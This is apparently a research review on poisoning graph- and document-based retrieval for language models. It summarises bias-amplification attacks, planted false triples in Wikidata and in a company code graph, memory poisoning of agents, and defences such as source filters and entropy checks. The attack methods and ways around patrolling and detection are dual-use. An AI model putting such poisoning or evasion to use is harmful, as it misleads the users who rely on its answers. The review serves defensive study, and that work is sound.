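Research with sentences instead of triples gives better evidence about the effect of content. Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases*, collected 64,142 short sentences from existing bias datasets. The sentences come in pairs, for example one that calls women bad drivers and one that says the same about men. For each BBQ question, the system retrieved ten sentences from the stereotyped half, the reversed half or the whole collection.

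Their score for ambiguous questions is the share of stereotyped answers minus the share of answers that go against the stereotype, so random errors cancel out. These are some of the results for gender, in percentage points:

| Model | No retrieval | Stereotyped sentences | Whole collection | Reversed sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 5.2 | 14.5 | 11.3 | 4.5 |
| Llama 3 8B (instruct) | 5.7 | 14.7 | 6.8 | 0.7 |
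| Mistral 7B (instruct) | −2.8 | 6.3 | 0.7 | −10.5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B (instruct) | −0.5 | 12.2 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| o4-mini | 2.1 | 9.7 | 7.2 | 4.8 |

All 16 models scored higher with stereotyped sentences than with reversed ones. Only the content of the sentences differed between the two conditions, so it must have caused the difference. This is the strongest evidence that stereotyped triples would also have some effect, since a triple and a one-line generalisation have much the same meaning. The effect is far smaller than in BiasKG, which raised the Llama models' agreement on the stereotype set by 32 to 51 points, but the triples in BiasKG could contain the answer itself.

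Three of the 16 models, including o4-mini, scored slightly higher for bias with reversed sentences than with no retrieval, although Zhang and colleagues write that reversed sentences reduced bias in every model. Perhaps any sentence about gender makes some models more likely to use gender in choosing an answer. Neutral sentences about the same groups would have tested this, but the experiment had none.

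The effect was much weaker when the context contained the answer. It was strong after only three sentences, then levelled off or declined as more were added, probably because later sentences were less relevant. A biased graph therefore wouldn't need to supply many triples to have this effect.

They also tried to counteract the content with a two-stage prompt, which first hides the words that identify the groups and gets a provisional answer, then tells the model to ignore stereotypes. Without retrieval, this prompt reduced the score of Qwen2.5 7B from 10.0 to 0.7. With stereotyped sentences in the prompt, the score fell only from 24.0 to 23.0. Under the same conditions, GPT-3.5 fell from 14.5 to zero, but the base version of Qwen2.5 14B rose from 14.0 to 20.4. How well an instruction offsets biased content evidently depends on the model.

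### A more powerful attack with documents

An attacker can also write biased material specifically to influence a model. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Amplification in RAG*, generate documents that present a stereotype as research, with invented studies and institutions. They score each draft on how credible and authoritative it sounds and how often it makes a model choose the biased answer, then use the scores to improve it. When the model gives a biased answer, the attack turns that answer into another document and adds it to the collection.

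Besides adding text, the attack moves the documents' stored vectors towards the vector of the expected question, puts the planted documents first in the index, and includes a prompt that encourages the model to treat them as fact. Someone who could only edit a web page could not do these last three things. The altered vectors may not have been necessary, though, because BM25, a search method that matches words and doesn't use vectors, also retrieved the planted documents every time.

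On positively framed gender questions from BBQ, GPT-4o-mini chose the biased answer 33% of the time before the attack and 80% after. The rate rose from 13% to 80% for Llama 3 8B and from 13% to 60% for DeepSeek-R1. It rose for every model on every topic tested.

Wang and colleagues don't state the number of questions, but most of the BBQ figures are multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests 15 questions in each cell. If so, 80% is 12 answers, with a 95% confidence interval from about 55% to 93%. A rise from 13% to 80% is still too large to be chance, but the experiment can't show which model is the most vulnerable or which kind of bias is easiest to amplify.

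There is again no control with neutral documents. On GPT-4o-mini, documents with hidden instructions produced biased answers in about 75% of cases, close to the full attack's 80%. But the rates of correct and biased answers add up to exactly 100% for the hidden instructions and not for the full attack. Wang and colleagues may have left some answers out of only one calculation, which would make the two rates of biased answers incomparable.

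### Slant without a false or offensive triple

A graph can also bias answers by including some true facts and omitting others. Suppose a graph lists five side effects for one medicine and only one for its rival, because nobody entered the rival's others. A model that has to answer from the graph will probably call the rival safer. Every triple is correct, so a person who checked the model's sources would find no errors. The same could happen with a graph that records one politician's scandals but not another's, or one company's product recalls but not its competitor's.

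Instructing the model to answer only from the supplied facts makes this worse. But even when the model may also use what it learned in training, nothing prompts it to look for missing facts if the supplied ones seem to answer the question.

Equal numbers on each side don't guarantee a neutral result either. When Zhang and colleagues retrieved from the whole collection, just under half of the retrieved sentences about gender were stereotyped, but GPT-3.5's score still doubled. Which groups the sentences cover also matters. In their Chinese test, adding stereotyped sentences moved the average score for religion away from the stereotype. One reason they suggest is that 81.5% of the religion questions with an informative context concerned Christians, compared with about 9% of the religious stereotypes in the collection.

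BiasKG and the two document studies all add material, so they can't measure the effect of leaving facts out. The deletion experiment in *GraphRAG-LTM* measured only whether answers got worse, not whether they came to favor one side. To measure slant by omission, an experimenter could take questions that compare two options, A and B, and prepare two versions of the graph, one without the unfavorable facts about A and the other without those about B. The effect is then

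$$\text{slant} = P(\text{prefers A} \mid \text{A's drawbacks removed}) - P(\text{prefers A} \mid \text{B's drawbacks removed}).$$

A model that ignored the graph would score zero, even if it had a strong preference, because that preference would be the same in both conditions. Running the test under both a strict and a permissive instruction would also show how much a model's own knowledge makes up for the missing facts.

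## Who can write to a knowledge graph, and would a false triple be noticed?

Many of the experiments on false triples used copies of Freebase, which nobody can edit any more. Google has shut it down, as *Overview of the Wikidata Vandalism Detection Task at WSDM Cup 2017* (2017) notes, and its data went to Wikidata. An attacker who can only add triples, like the one in the Freebase experiments, would now need a live graph, such as a public graph, a graph extracted from documents, a company's own database, or the memory an AI agent builds for itself.

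### Who can edit Wikidata

Anyone can edit most of Wikidata, even without an account, and other volunteers can undo the edit. Administrators can *semi-protect* an item, which blocks edits from people with no account or a very new one. According to Wikimedia Phabricator, the public tracker for Wikimedia's software work, volunteers agreed to semi-protect every item used by 500 or more Wikimedia pages; another entry there dates the rule to 2019. Some administrators had resisted long protection because many Wikipedia contributors have no established account on Wikidata.

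Wales and the United Kingdom are almost certainly above the threshold for protection. But Wikidata stores each triple with its subject, so an attacker needs only one unprotected subject on the path a retriever follows.

Trusted users also *patrol* edits, which means that they look at an edit and mark it as checked. The software does this automatically for bots, administrators and other trusted accounts. An engineer put the share of automatic marks at 97.3% of all edits in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Consider injecting only non-autopatrolled edits of Wikidata to recent changes*, a discussion that was active in June 2026. The engineer also took samples of about 1,000 Wikidata edits from the lists of recent changes on two Wikipedias:

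| Sample | Marked automatically | Patrolled by hand | Not patrolled |
|---|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | 963 | 17 | 18 |
| French Wikipedia | 958 | 8 | 34 |

Of the edits that the software didn't trust, people had patrolled about half in the English sample and a fifth in the French one. The numbers are small, and volunteers may have read some of the other edits without marking them or patrolled them later. *Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2025) gives a rate of about 10 edits per second, so the remaining 2.7% would come to roughly 23,000 a day. Automatic marking also means that a bot can import a database containing errors without anyone having to check them.

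Wikidata also has rules for each relation, and a program lists the statements that break them. *Building automated vandalism detection tools for Wikidata* (2017) gives the example of a cat listed as a person's spouse. The rules alert editors but don't block anything, and they catch nonsense more easily than plausible falsehoods. The Freebase attack used wrong answers of the same type as the right ones, so (Wales, contained in, France) would pass a check on types. A rule that allows only one value might flag it, because Wales would then be listed in two countries, but an extra language for Chile wouldn't break such a rule.

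### What automatic detection catches

ORES, the program that helped Wikidata's patrollers find vandalism when Trokhymovych and colleagues wrote, dates from 2016. It relies mainly on information about the editor and the edit, plus a few simple checks, such as whether a date of birth changed. Their proposed replacement, Graph2Text, also reads what the edit changed:

1. A program compares the item before and after the edit and writes each change as text. It replaces code numbers with English names and adds a label for whether the edit inserted, removed or altered something.
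2. A small multilingual language model, with about 178 million parameters, scores each change, and the program averages the scores.
3. A second model combines this average with other information, such as the age of the editor's account, to estimate how likely it is that somebody will revert the edit.

They trained and tested it on 4.84 million edits that people made through Wikidata's web interface between September 2021 and September 2023, keeping the last three months for the test. When given one reverted edit and one that stood, Graph2Text scored the reverted edit higher 92.4% of the time. With Graph2Text, patrollers could find 90% of the vandalism by reviewing 9% of the edits. To find 99%, they would have to review 29% of the edits, compared with 55% with ORES.

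"Vandalism" here means an edit that somebody reverted. A false triple that nobody noticed counts as a good edit in the training data and the test, so a detector could get a perfect score without catching any such triples. The 2017 overview estimated that about 1% of edits in the existing collections were vandalism wrongly labelled as harmless, which would have meant 800,000 missed cases in Wikidata's history to that point. Trokhymovych and colleagues also had an experienced editor judge 1,000 edits, and Graph2Text did about as well on the 755 that the editor was sure about. This check covers plausible falsehoods only if the editor compared the facts with a source.

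The study also found that volunteers reverted 11% of insertions, compared with 29% of changes and 35% of removals, so an attacker's edits would be least likely to be undone if they added triples. That may be because most additions are honest, or because a new statement attracts less attention than a missing one. The code is public, and the researchers acknowledge that someone could use it to design edits that escape detection. Graph2Text also ignores changes to qualifiers and ranks, the labels described below that show when a statement holds and whether editors still accept it.

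### How long errors last

Vandalism of non-English text on Wikidata lasts more than twice as long as vandalism of English text, according to the same study. Nobody appears to have measured how long a plausible false triple typically lasts, and measuring it directly would mean planting falsehoods in a public resource.

Unintentional errors can last for years. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) describes an audit of 557 questions about obscure facts from Wikidata. Wikidata still placed the headquarters of Roku, a streaming company, in Los Gatos, although Roku had moved to San Jose in 2019. Wikidata also gave 2015 as the founding year of a medical college that Wikipedia dates to 2017. When the researchers corrected five answers in their key, models they had marked wrong turned out to be right. In such cases, a system that follows the graph would replace the model's correct answer with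 a wrong one.

*Disjointness Violations in Wikidata* (2024) describes vandalism as infrequent on Wikidata and less common than on Wikipedia. Many of the problems it found were simple misreadings, such as an entry that classified "linguistic rights activist" as a kind of social movement.

Obscure items are probably the easiest to falsify, since few people watch them and the rule on heavily used items doesn't protect them. Models also have the least information about them, and *ClashEval* found that models follow the context more readily when they are less confident in their own answers. But false triples about obscure items would affect fewer answers, because few people ask about them.

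### How Wikidata reaches language models

In October 2025, Wikimedia Deutschland, the German association that develops Wikidata, opened a free vector database of Wikidata's contents, which programs can search by meaning. Its *Toward Reliable Generative AIs* (2025) presents the database as a way to make language models more transparent and reliable. Developers can connect it to a model through RAG or through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking models to outside tools. A Wikidata MCP server lets a model find entities by keyword or by meaning, according to a conference listing, pretalx's *Philippe Saadé*.

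heise online's *Wikidata, world's largest structured knowledge DB, offers MCP access* puts the graph at around 119 million entries and its volunteers at around 24,000, or one volunteer for every 5,000 entries. Any system that works from a copy also has a problem with timing. If a developer copies the graph while a false triple is in it, the copy keeps that triple until the next update, even if volunteers removed the original within minutes.

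### What a triple leaves out

A document usually gives the reader some way to judge a claim. If a local newspaper wrote in 2019 that a factory "may close next year, according to a union official", the reader knows the date and the source, and can see that the closure was only a possibility. The triple (factory, closed in, 2020) contains none of this. An attacker can forge these details in a document, as the invented histories in KEPo showed, but a reader can at least look up a named source.

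Wikidata preserves part of this information by attaching three things to a statement:

- A **reference** gives the source.
- A **qualifier** adds a detail, such as the year in which a population figure was correct. *Understanding Wikidata Qualifiers* (2026) gives the example of a per capita income of 31,800 New Zealand dollars for Albany, with qualifiers that give the year 2018 and the New Zealand census.
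- A **rank** is "preferred", "normal" or "deprecated". Editors use the last for values that they know contain errors, and another qualifier can give the reason.

Every Wikidata statement should have at least one reference, but some references give little support. *SQuIREL* (2026), a method for measuring how well Wikidata documents an entity, leaves out references that only record an import from another Wikimedia project, because these don't satisfy Wikidata's policy. An attacker can also give a false triple a reference that looks convincing unless someone opens it.

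Most of the retrieval designs described at the start leave out this information, because a plain triple has no place for a source, date or rank. GraphRAG is a partial exception, since its local search also supplies related source text.

Leaving out details such as dates and ranks can mislead a model even when nobody has attacked the graph. Wikidata may list several populations for a town, each correct for a different year, which seem to contradict each other when the years are missing. A pipeline that ignores ranks could also give the model a statement that editors have already marked as wrong. If a model often receives triples that seem to disagree, another contradiction is only weak evidence of poisoning.

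### Mistakes made during extraction

An extracted graph contains unintentional errors as well as any triples an attacker plants through the source documents, and both reach the prompt by the same route.

*A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) analyzes 6,014 triples that a language model extracted while researching 100 questions. Of these, 1.48% were related to the evidence but not directly stated in it, 0.65% had no basis in it, and 0.27% distorted its meaning. In one case, the model reversed cause and effect, writing that misrepresentation in the media worsened legal barriers when, according to the evidence, legal barriers worsened the misrepresentation.

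The last two groups make up 0.92% of the triples. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the triples in a graph is wrong and a prompt contains $n$ of them, the chance that at least one is wrong is

$$1 - (1 - \varepsilon)^n,$$

assuming that errors are independent. For $\varepsilon = 0.0092$ and $n = 50$, this is about 37%. Most of those errors would have no bearing on the question.

The false triples in the Freebase attack made up a smaller share of the graph than these unintentional errors, but on WebQSP they did far more harm than random false triples. The content and position of false triples therefore seem to matter more than the overall error rate.

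*RAKG* (2025) used a language model to check each extracted item against the source text. About 91.3% of the entities passed, as did 94.5% of the networks of relations around them. These results imply more errors than the 2.4% in *A Tale of Two Graphs*, but the two papers count different things, so the figures don't show which system extracts more accurately.

Extraction can also drop a negation. In an example from *LinearRAG* (2025), the sentence "Einstein did not win the Nobel Prize for his theory of relativity" can become a triple stating that he did.

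The extracting model may also add facts from its own memory. *GraphMERT* (2025), a study of biomedical graphs, found that a general language model misread the relations it was supposed to use and filled in from its background knowledge. The accuracy of its triples improved more when the check accepted generally known facts than when it accepted only what the text supported. A triple that appears to come from a company's documents may therefore come from the extracting model's own parameters, and the answering model then receives it as outside evidence.

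### Company databases

The public can't write to a private graph, but many employees and programs may be able to. *Oracle Poisoning* tested this on a working graph of about 42 million nodes that describes a company's software, such as which function calls which. AI agents query the graph through MCP, over a connection that used one shared database session without separate permissions for each user, so anyone who could log in could also write. An outsider would need to trick a user into running a command or compromise the software that fills the graph.

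The researchers added 19 nodes across five scenarios, or 0.000045% of the graph, and removed them afterwards. In one scenario, they invented a function that makes user input safe before it reaches a database. Before the false entries were added, an agent answered that it couldn't confirm any such protection. With them in place, the agent concluded that the risk appeared to be mitigated. Other records didn't support this, which the agent explained by saying that companies don't track every code change.

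The experiments covered nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. With directed queries, the most favorable case for the attacker, the models accepted the false entry in all 269 valid trials when the forgery was moderately careful. With open-ended prompts, acceptance fell to between 3% and 55%, so the wording of the request matters here too.

How the data arrived also mattered. GPT-5.1 never accepted the false data when the researchers pasted it into the prompt, but always did when a tool returned it. In most of the experiments in earlier sections, triples were pasted into the prompt, so the results may underestimate the risk for agents, though this contrast comes from one model.

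An employee would have had little chance of spotting the false entries by looking at the graph, because it kept no record of where each entry came from. The private graph had fewer possible attackers than Wikidata, which anyone can edit, but Wikidata keeps a public history of every change, which makes attackers easier to find.

### Graphs that agents write for themselves

Some AI agents keep notes between tasks, and several memory systems store these notes as a graph. *ShadowMerge* (2026) names Mem0, a commercial memory framework, as one example. The agent's software extracts entities and relations from past work and retrieves them later. Nobody monitors such a graph, and it normally grows by adding whatever the agent has just read.

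*MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on agent memory, describes the process in two equations. If $M_t$ is the memory after session $t$, $\tau_t$ the record of that session and $x_t$ the user's request, then

$$M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t), \qquad c_t = \rho(M_{t-1}, x_t),$$

where $U$ is the step that updates the memory and $\rho$ the step that retrieves the context $c_t$ for a new session. The attacker changes only what a tool returns during one session. That false output becomes part of $\tau_t$, the update can write it into $M_t$, and later sessions can retrieve it. The attacker doesn't have to be present again or touch the memory directly.

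*ShadowMerge* presents an attack on graph memories that works through conflicting relations. It argues that earlier research concentrated on memories stored as text and largely neglected graph memories that several users share. Sharing would make such an attack worse, because what one user tells the agent could affect what it tells another.

### Known incidents

As of October 2026, there appears to be no documented case of a deliberately planted false triple causing a deployed language model to give a wrong answer. The closest cases involve voice assistants and search engines that read out or displayed a stored fact.

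Trokhymovych and colleagues recount that in 2017 somebody vandalized Wikidata's entry for Bulgaria, and iPhone users who asked for the country's national anthem got the answer "Despacito", a pop song. In July 2018, Siri wrongly told a user that the comics writer Stan Lee had died. Gizmodo traced the error to a Wikidata user who had added a date of death.

A similar error appeared in Google Search on 12 August 2026, when a fact panel listed that day as the date Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, died. McNeal (2026), in *Google Search corrects results after prematurely declaring OpenAI CEO Sam Altman dead*, linked the error to vandalism of his Wikipedia page. According to Dagens PS's *Google dödförklarade Sam Altman*, the Wikimedia Foundation said that editors had reversed each false version within 1 to 43 minutes. Complex's *No, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Isn't Dead* reports that the false date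 stayed on Google for a few hours. If both accounts are right, Google probably still showed the false date after editors had removed it from Wikipedia.

Google acknowledged that vandalism of public sources can affect its results, but did not confirm that this result came from Wikipedia. The OECD's *Google AI System Displays False Death Report of OpenAI CEO* (2026) classifies the event as an AI incident, in a summary marked as AI-generated. None of these accounts shows a language model answering from a false triple.

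A language model would probably have rejected "Despacito" as a national anthem. It would have had more trouble with the two deaths, because a model can't know from its training whether somebody died this morning. The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that none has occurred, because users of a language model often see only the answer, not the triples behind it, and so would have no reason to suspect the graph.

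## Which defences work against false triples?

In published tests, the most effective defence against false triples has been a list of approved documents. With such a list, a system can ignore text from unknown sources without checking whether it is true. Defences that examine the content have mostly missed the falsehoods, or stopped them by making the system refuse to answer.

Test results can make a defence look better than it is. A system that refuses every question has an attack success rate of zero, so the rate means little without the accuracy on ordinary questions. Many researchers also test only against an attacker who doesn't know about the defence.

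### Checking sources while the graph is built

An operator can rate each source and attach the rating to its text. In one test of GragPoison, the attack that plants a relation many questions share, every paragraph carried a written score, 5 out of 5 for clean sources and 3 out of 5 for questionable ones. The attack's success rate on MuSiQue fell from 89.2% to 45.7%, but the test was easy for the defence because the experimenters apparently knew which sources to mark down. An attacker who can write to a trusted source would also get the high score for the planted text.

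Another option is to accept a triple only if it appears in several independent sources. If the rule requires three sources, an attacker has to plant the falsehood in three places that don't copy from each other. But the rule also rejects true facts that have too few sources. A company's maintenance record may be the only source for what it contains, and a newly changed fact starts out in one source while many older ones still have the outdated version.

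The software could also settle contradictions, for example by keeping the more recent of two conflicting relations. But KEPo, the attack by Chen and colleagues, presents its false claim as the latest development, so this rule would favor the attacker unless the date came from a source the attacker couldn't write to.

### A comparison on building regulations

*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (November 2026), a master's thesis, compares two attacks and a three-part defence on one system. The researcher registered the hypotheses and thresholds before the first attack, which makes selective reporting harder. The researcher also wrote the questions and built the defence.

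The system was LightRAG, with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash writing the answers. Its graph came from UK government guidance on building regulations and had 12,113 entities and 22,751 relations. The 150 questions were about values such as the minimum width of an escape stair, and the attacker tried to substitute a wrong value. An attack succeeded if, in at least two of three runs, the answer gave the attacker's value and left out the right one.

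The passage attack followed PoisonedRAG's method. The graph attack, modeled on GragPoison, planted a competing relation on an entity that also occurs elsewhere in the guidance. With five passages per question, the passage attack succeeded on 33 of the 150 questions and the graph attack on 22, although the researcher had predicted that the graph attack would succeed more often.

This doesn't establish that passages are the better route for an attack. Only the passage attack succeeded on 20 questions and only the graph attack on nine, a difference that is not significant at the study's threshold after correction for multiple tests. The graph attack was also weaker than the original GragPoison because it left out the claim that the false relation is more recent, which the thesis describes as the most influential part of the cover story. Among the 60 questions whose attacked entity was shared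 with another target, where a graph attack should do best, the split was nearly even, at 11 to 9.

The success rates understate the damage from both attacks. The right value was missing from about 60% of answers under the passage attack and about half under the graph attack. The passage attack also worked without the graph, lowering accuracy on the targeted questions from 92% to 71% when LightRAG retrieved only text.

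### Three checks on the same system

The defence had three parts, which the researcher could switch on separately.

A *source filter* ranked each retrieved passage $c$ for a question $q$ by

$$S(c) = \alpha\, S_{\text{similarity}}(c,q) + \beta\, S_{\text{trust}}(c) - \gamma\, S_{\text{outlier}}(c).$$

The trust score was 2 if the passage came from a document on the approved list and the document's digital fingerprint matched, and −1 if the passage could not be traced to the list. The outlier score penalized near-duplicates and passages that only one retrieval method had found.

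A *value check* compared numbers in the graph with a table of 145 official values and deleted relations that contradicted the table. An *answer check* used a small language model to test whether the cited evidence supported each sentence of the answer. If the evidence didn't clearly support a sentence, the system withheld the answer and told the user to consult the original document.

The researcher tested all eight combinations against the graph attack on 72 poisoned questions, with 78 untargeted questions for comparison. These are the main results, counting refusals as wrong answers:

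| Checks switched on | Attack succeeded | Refused | Right answers, poisoned questions | Right answers, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 0% | 42.1% | 89.7% |
| Source filter | 2.3% | 0% | 85.6% | 92.3% |
| Value check | 16.7% | 0% | 44.9% | 87.2% |
| Answer check | 4.6% | 72.2% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| Source filter and answer check | 0% | 76.9% | 19.4% | 32.1% |

(The refusals in the third column are for the poisoned questions.)

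With all three checks on, no attack succeeded, but the system refused about 80% of the poisoned questions and answered only 17% correctly. It would have done better with no defence. The answer check never found a contradiction in this experiment. It withheld answers because it couldn't confirm them, partly because LightRAG cites whole files and the check compared each sentence with many unrelated passages.

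The value check made no measurable difference. Its table covered about half of the questions, and most of the attack's false claims were about where a rule applies, which can't be checked against a table of numbers. The check removed only relations, so the planted passages stayed in the prompt.

The source filter provided nearly all of the protection, without detecting any false claims. The planted documents were not on its source list, so their passages ranked too low to reach the prompt.

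### The route the filter missed

A few attacks still succeeded with the source filter on, although no planted passage had reached the model. When LightRAG builds the graph, it writes short descriptions of entities and relations, which it later gives to the model along with the passages. A description can merge material from several documents without recording which ones. The researcher captured the full prompt three times for each of two questions where the attack had succeeded. In all six prompts, the false claim appeared in the descriptions and not in the passages.

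The same gap appeared in a test with a true document. The researcher added a real 2026 amendment to the collection and wrote 20 questions that depended on it. The system answered 3 correctly without the amendment, 16 when it was on the approved list, and 17 when it was in the collection but off the list. The filter should have blocked the amendment in the last case, but the amendment's wording reached the prompt through the descriptions for at least 14 of the 16 questions where the researcher could trace it.

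The filter therefore does less harm than expected, but it also protects less. Checking the list before LightRAG builds the graph would keep planted documents out. But unless someone keeps the list current, it would also keep out new amendments, and accuracy on questions about them would presumably fall to about 3 in 20.

The thesis also tested three attackers who knew the defence, each targeting a different check. None did better than the ordinary graph attack, even with the defence off, and none succeeded with all three checks on. But each attacker wrote the false text only once. The researcher planned, but never ran, an attack that would repeatedly consult the answer check and revise the text. None of the three attackers targeted the descriptions, where a knowledgeable attacker would now start.

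The researcher also didn't test the defence against the passage attack, the more successful of the two attacks. An approved list would probably stop most of that attack, because its text also came from unlisted documents. The fingerprints should expose later changes to an approved document, including the small rewrites that Wen and colleagues used and the swapped names in LogicPoison. They can't detect false information that was already in the document when the operator approved it.

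### Filtering retrieved facts by consistency

Some filters drop a passage that disagrees with the rest of what the system retrieves. The outlier score in the building study did this by comparing retrieval methods. On a collection that contained nothing false, the filter left accuracy unchanged when the comparison used one of LightRAG's two graph searches, but lowered it by 32 points when the comparison used the other.

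RobustRAG, a method for prose passages, splits the retrieved text into groups, has the model answer from each group separately and combines the answers. If a planted passage affects only one group, the others can outvote it. Triples are harder to separate this way because a multi-hop answer may need several of them together. The falsehood may also be in an entity description that belongs in every group.

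The thesis reviews a method that breaks a multi-hop question into steps and checks each one for inconsistencies. That suits a graph better, but it works only if something contradicts the false triple. If the graph's only triple about a supplier is false, the method finds no conflict. The thesis also cites a test in which an attacker got past a filter trained on clean text by editing about 1% of the characters, recovering most of the attack's success.

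### Filtering by the model's uncertainty

A conflict with the model's own knowledge should also be detectable, because it tends to make the model less certain. *TruthfulRAG* (Liu, Shang and Zhang, AAAI 2026) uses this idea. It extracts triples from the retrieved text, joins them into a small graph, and collects paths of up to two hops from the entities in the question. The model then answers once without any path and once with each path $z$.

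For each answer, the system calculates the *entropy*, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible tokens and low when it strongly favors one. With $L$ tokens in the answer and $p_i^{(t)}$ as the probability of the $i$-th candidate at position $t$, the average entropy is

$$H = -\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\sum_{i} p_i^{(t)} \log_2 p_i^{(t)}.$$

The change that a path causes is

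$$\Delta H_z = H(\text{answer with } z) - H(\text{answer without context}).$$

A large increase suggests that the path contradicts what the model learned in training. The system keeps only the paths whose increase exceeds a threshold, and the model answers from those. Liu and colleagues assume that the retrieved text is right and the model needs correcting.

Using a graph and an entropy filter raised GPT-4o-mini's average accuracy on four sets of questions from 68.6% with ordinary retrieval to 78.8%. Accuracy also rose slightly on two sets without conflicts. Most of the gain came from the graph, since removing the entropy filter lowered accuracy by only 0.2 to 2.9 points.

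The experiments did not include poisoning, and one benchmark contains deliberately counterfactual text that a faithful model is supposed to follow. If a planted triple contradicts the model's internal knowledge, the filter is likely to select it because of that contradiction.

Reversing the filter, so that it discards paths that raise uncertainty, would protect some known facts but fail in two other situations. These invented cases show why:

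| Case | Entropy without context | Entropy with the triple | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known fact, false triple that causes doubt | 0.2 | 1.0 | +0.8 |
| Known fact, false triple that convinces the model | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Private fact, true triple | 3.0 | 0.2 | −2.8 |
| Private fact, false triple | 3.0 | 0.2 | −2.8 |

Entropy measures uncertainty, so it doesn't rise when the model moves confidently from one answer to another. For a private fact, true and false triples reduce the model's uncertainty equally. The reversed filter would also discard true corrections, because they contradict the model's knowledge as false triples do.

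### Simple defences that failed

Several cheaper defences did almost nothing against GragPoison, which succeeded on 81% to 98% of questions without any defence:

| Defence | Idea | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the question | The planted text may match only the original wording | Success fell by at most 2.9 points |
| Let the model use its own knowledge | It may notice the falsehood | Success fell by 0.9 to 5.8 points |
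| Compare the reasoning in three answers | Conflicting facts may make the reasoning unstable | Prevented about 10% of attacks on two sets of questions and had no useful effect on a third |
| Flag text with unusual perplexity | Machine-written text may be less predictable | Little better than chance for text by GPT-4o |

Rephrasing the question fails because any wording of a question about Cardiff still leads to Cardiff's node. The perplexity test was somewhat better on text written by Llama 3.1 8B, but to catch 80% of the planted text it also flagged 60% of the clean text. Wen and colleagues also conclude that their small edits can evade state-of-the-art defences.

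A warning in the prompt helps mainly with facts the model already knows, as Lai and Huang's news tests showed.

Asking the model how sure it is doesn't solve the problem either. In the building study, the model rated its confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. With a clean collection, 91% of the answers it rated 5 were right. After the passage attack, only 62% were, and the model still rated three quarters of its answers 5.

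Some systems, such as GCR, let a second, general model choose the final answer. But Zhao and colleagues' test with RoG showed that this offers little protection if most of that model's input is false.

### Training on corrupted graphs

A model might learn to handle false triples if its training includes them. Fei, Fei and colleagues tested this on Qwen 7B in *DMI-RAG*, a poster at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. They report that standard graph-based systems lose over 20% when 10% of the links in a graph are corrupt.

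Their training teaches the model to favour the answer it would give from a clean graph over the one from a corrupted graph. It also trains the model to represent a subgraph similarly to a harmless variation of it and differently from a corrupted version. A separate model produces the corruptions and gets better at this as the main model improves, so the training examples become harder.

The researchers corrupted up to 30% of the links in a graph based on Wikidata, adding, deleting and altering links in equal parts. The table gives exact-match scores on HotpotQA, and its last column shows the share of the clean score that the model lost. ATM is an earlier method that trains models on adversarial text.

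| Method | Clean graph | 30% corrupted | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 38.2 | 19.5 | 49.0% |
| RobustRAG | 41.7 | 28.9 | 30.7% |
| ATM | 43.1 | 30.2 | 29.9% |
| DMI-RAG | 46.2 | 39.8 | 13.9% |

When 10% of links were corrupted, accuracy fell by 4.2% for DMI-RAG and 12.3% for ATM. DMI-RAG's training did not reduce accuracy on clean data, but it took three or four rounds of about 13 hours each on 16 high-end processors, and answers took 38% longer. The method requires access to the model's weights.

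These results are promising for graphs with many scattered errors. In a targeted attack like the one on Freebase, however, the attacker puts a few false triples where the retriever is likely to pick them up, and a model that has learned to cope with a graph that is 30% wrong can still accept one of them.

Fei and colleagues also report that the defence withstood three attackers who had full knowledge of it. They give these results mainly as detection rates, so it isn't clear how many wrong answers the attackers caused. The source is also a two-page poster, which is limited evidence for such a broad claim.

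### Faithfulness helps true and false triples alike

Much of the research on conflicts between context and memory is meant to make models follow the context more closely. This is reasonable when the context is right, but it probably also makes models more likely to follow a false triple.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Continuously Steering LLMs Sensitivity to Contextual Knowledge with Proxy Models*, made this tendency adjustable. They trained one small model to follow the context and another to follow its memory. At each token, the difference between the two models' scores, $D_P - D_N$, shifts the scores $D_L$ of a large model:

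$$\text{next token} \sim \operatorname{softmax}\left[D_L + \alpha\,(D_P - D_N)\right].$$

A positive $\alpha$ pushes the large model toward the context and a negative $\alpha$ pushes it toward memory. The large model's weights don't change.

Their main test is direct evidence of the danger, although they present it as a success. They chose questions that the large model answered correctly unaided, then supplied text supporting a different answer. The model had to choose between the two, and the altered answer counted as correct. With a single sentence as context, which is the closest condition to a triple, the results on questions from MuSiQue were:

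| Model | No adjustment | Instruction to follow the context | Adjusted toward the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 55% | 69% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 57% | 68% | 90% |

Each figure in this table is the share of questions on which the model switched from a correct answer to an altered one. The table measures harm for a system whose graph is out of date or poisoned.

Setting $\alpha$ to −2 instead reduced Qwen's score for following the context by 32.8 points on a 100-point scale. Both settings modestly lowered its score on a sample of exam questions testing general ability, from 86.5% without adjustment to 85.0% at −2 and 83.1% at +2. But the operator has to choose the setting, and the right choice depends on whether the context is true.

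*Parametric pruning* serves the same goal by weakening the model's memory. Developers remove parts of the network that seem to store facts, so that the model has less knowledge that could conflict with the context. If this works as intended, it also removes the knowledge that might have led the model to reject a false triple, though neuron experiments by Augenstein's group suggest that some of that knowledge may remain.

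A simple calculation shows when more faithfulness pays. Suppose that a model knows a share $k$ of the answers, that a share $t$ of the retrieved triples is true, and that the model follows the triple with probability $c$ whenever it disagrees with memory. If these are independent, the model's accuracy is

$$A = k\,[1 - (1-t)\,c] + (1-k)\,t\,c = k + c\,(t - k).$$

Following the context more often therefore helps when the graph is right more often than the model, and does harm when it is right less often. The next table uses invented values, with a model that knows 60% of the public facts and 5% of the private ones:

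| Situation | Follows the triple 50% of the time | Follows it 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Public facts, 95% of triples true | 78% | 92% |
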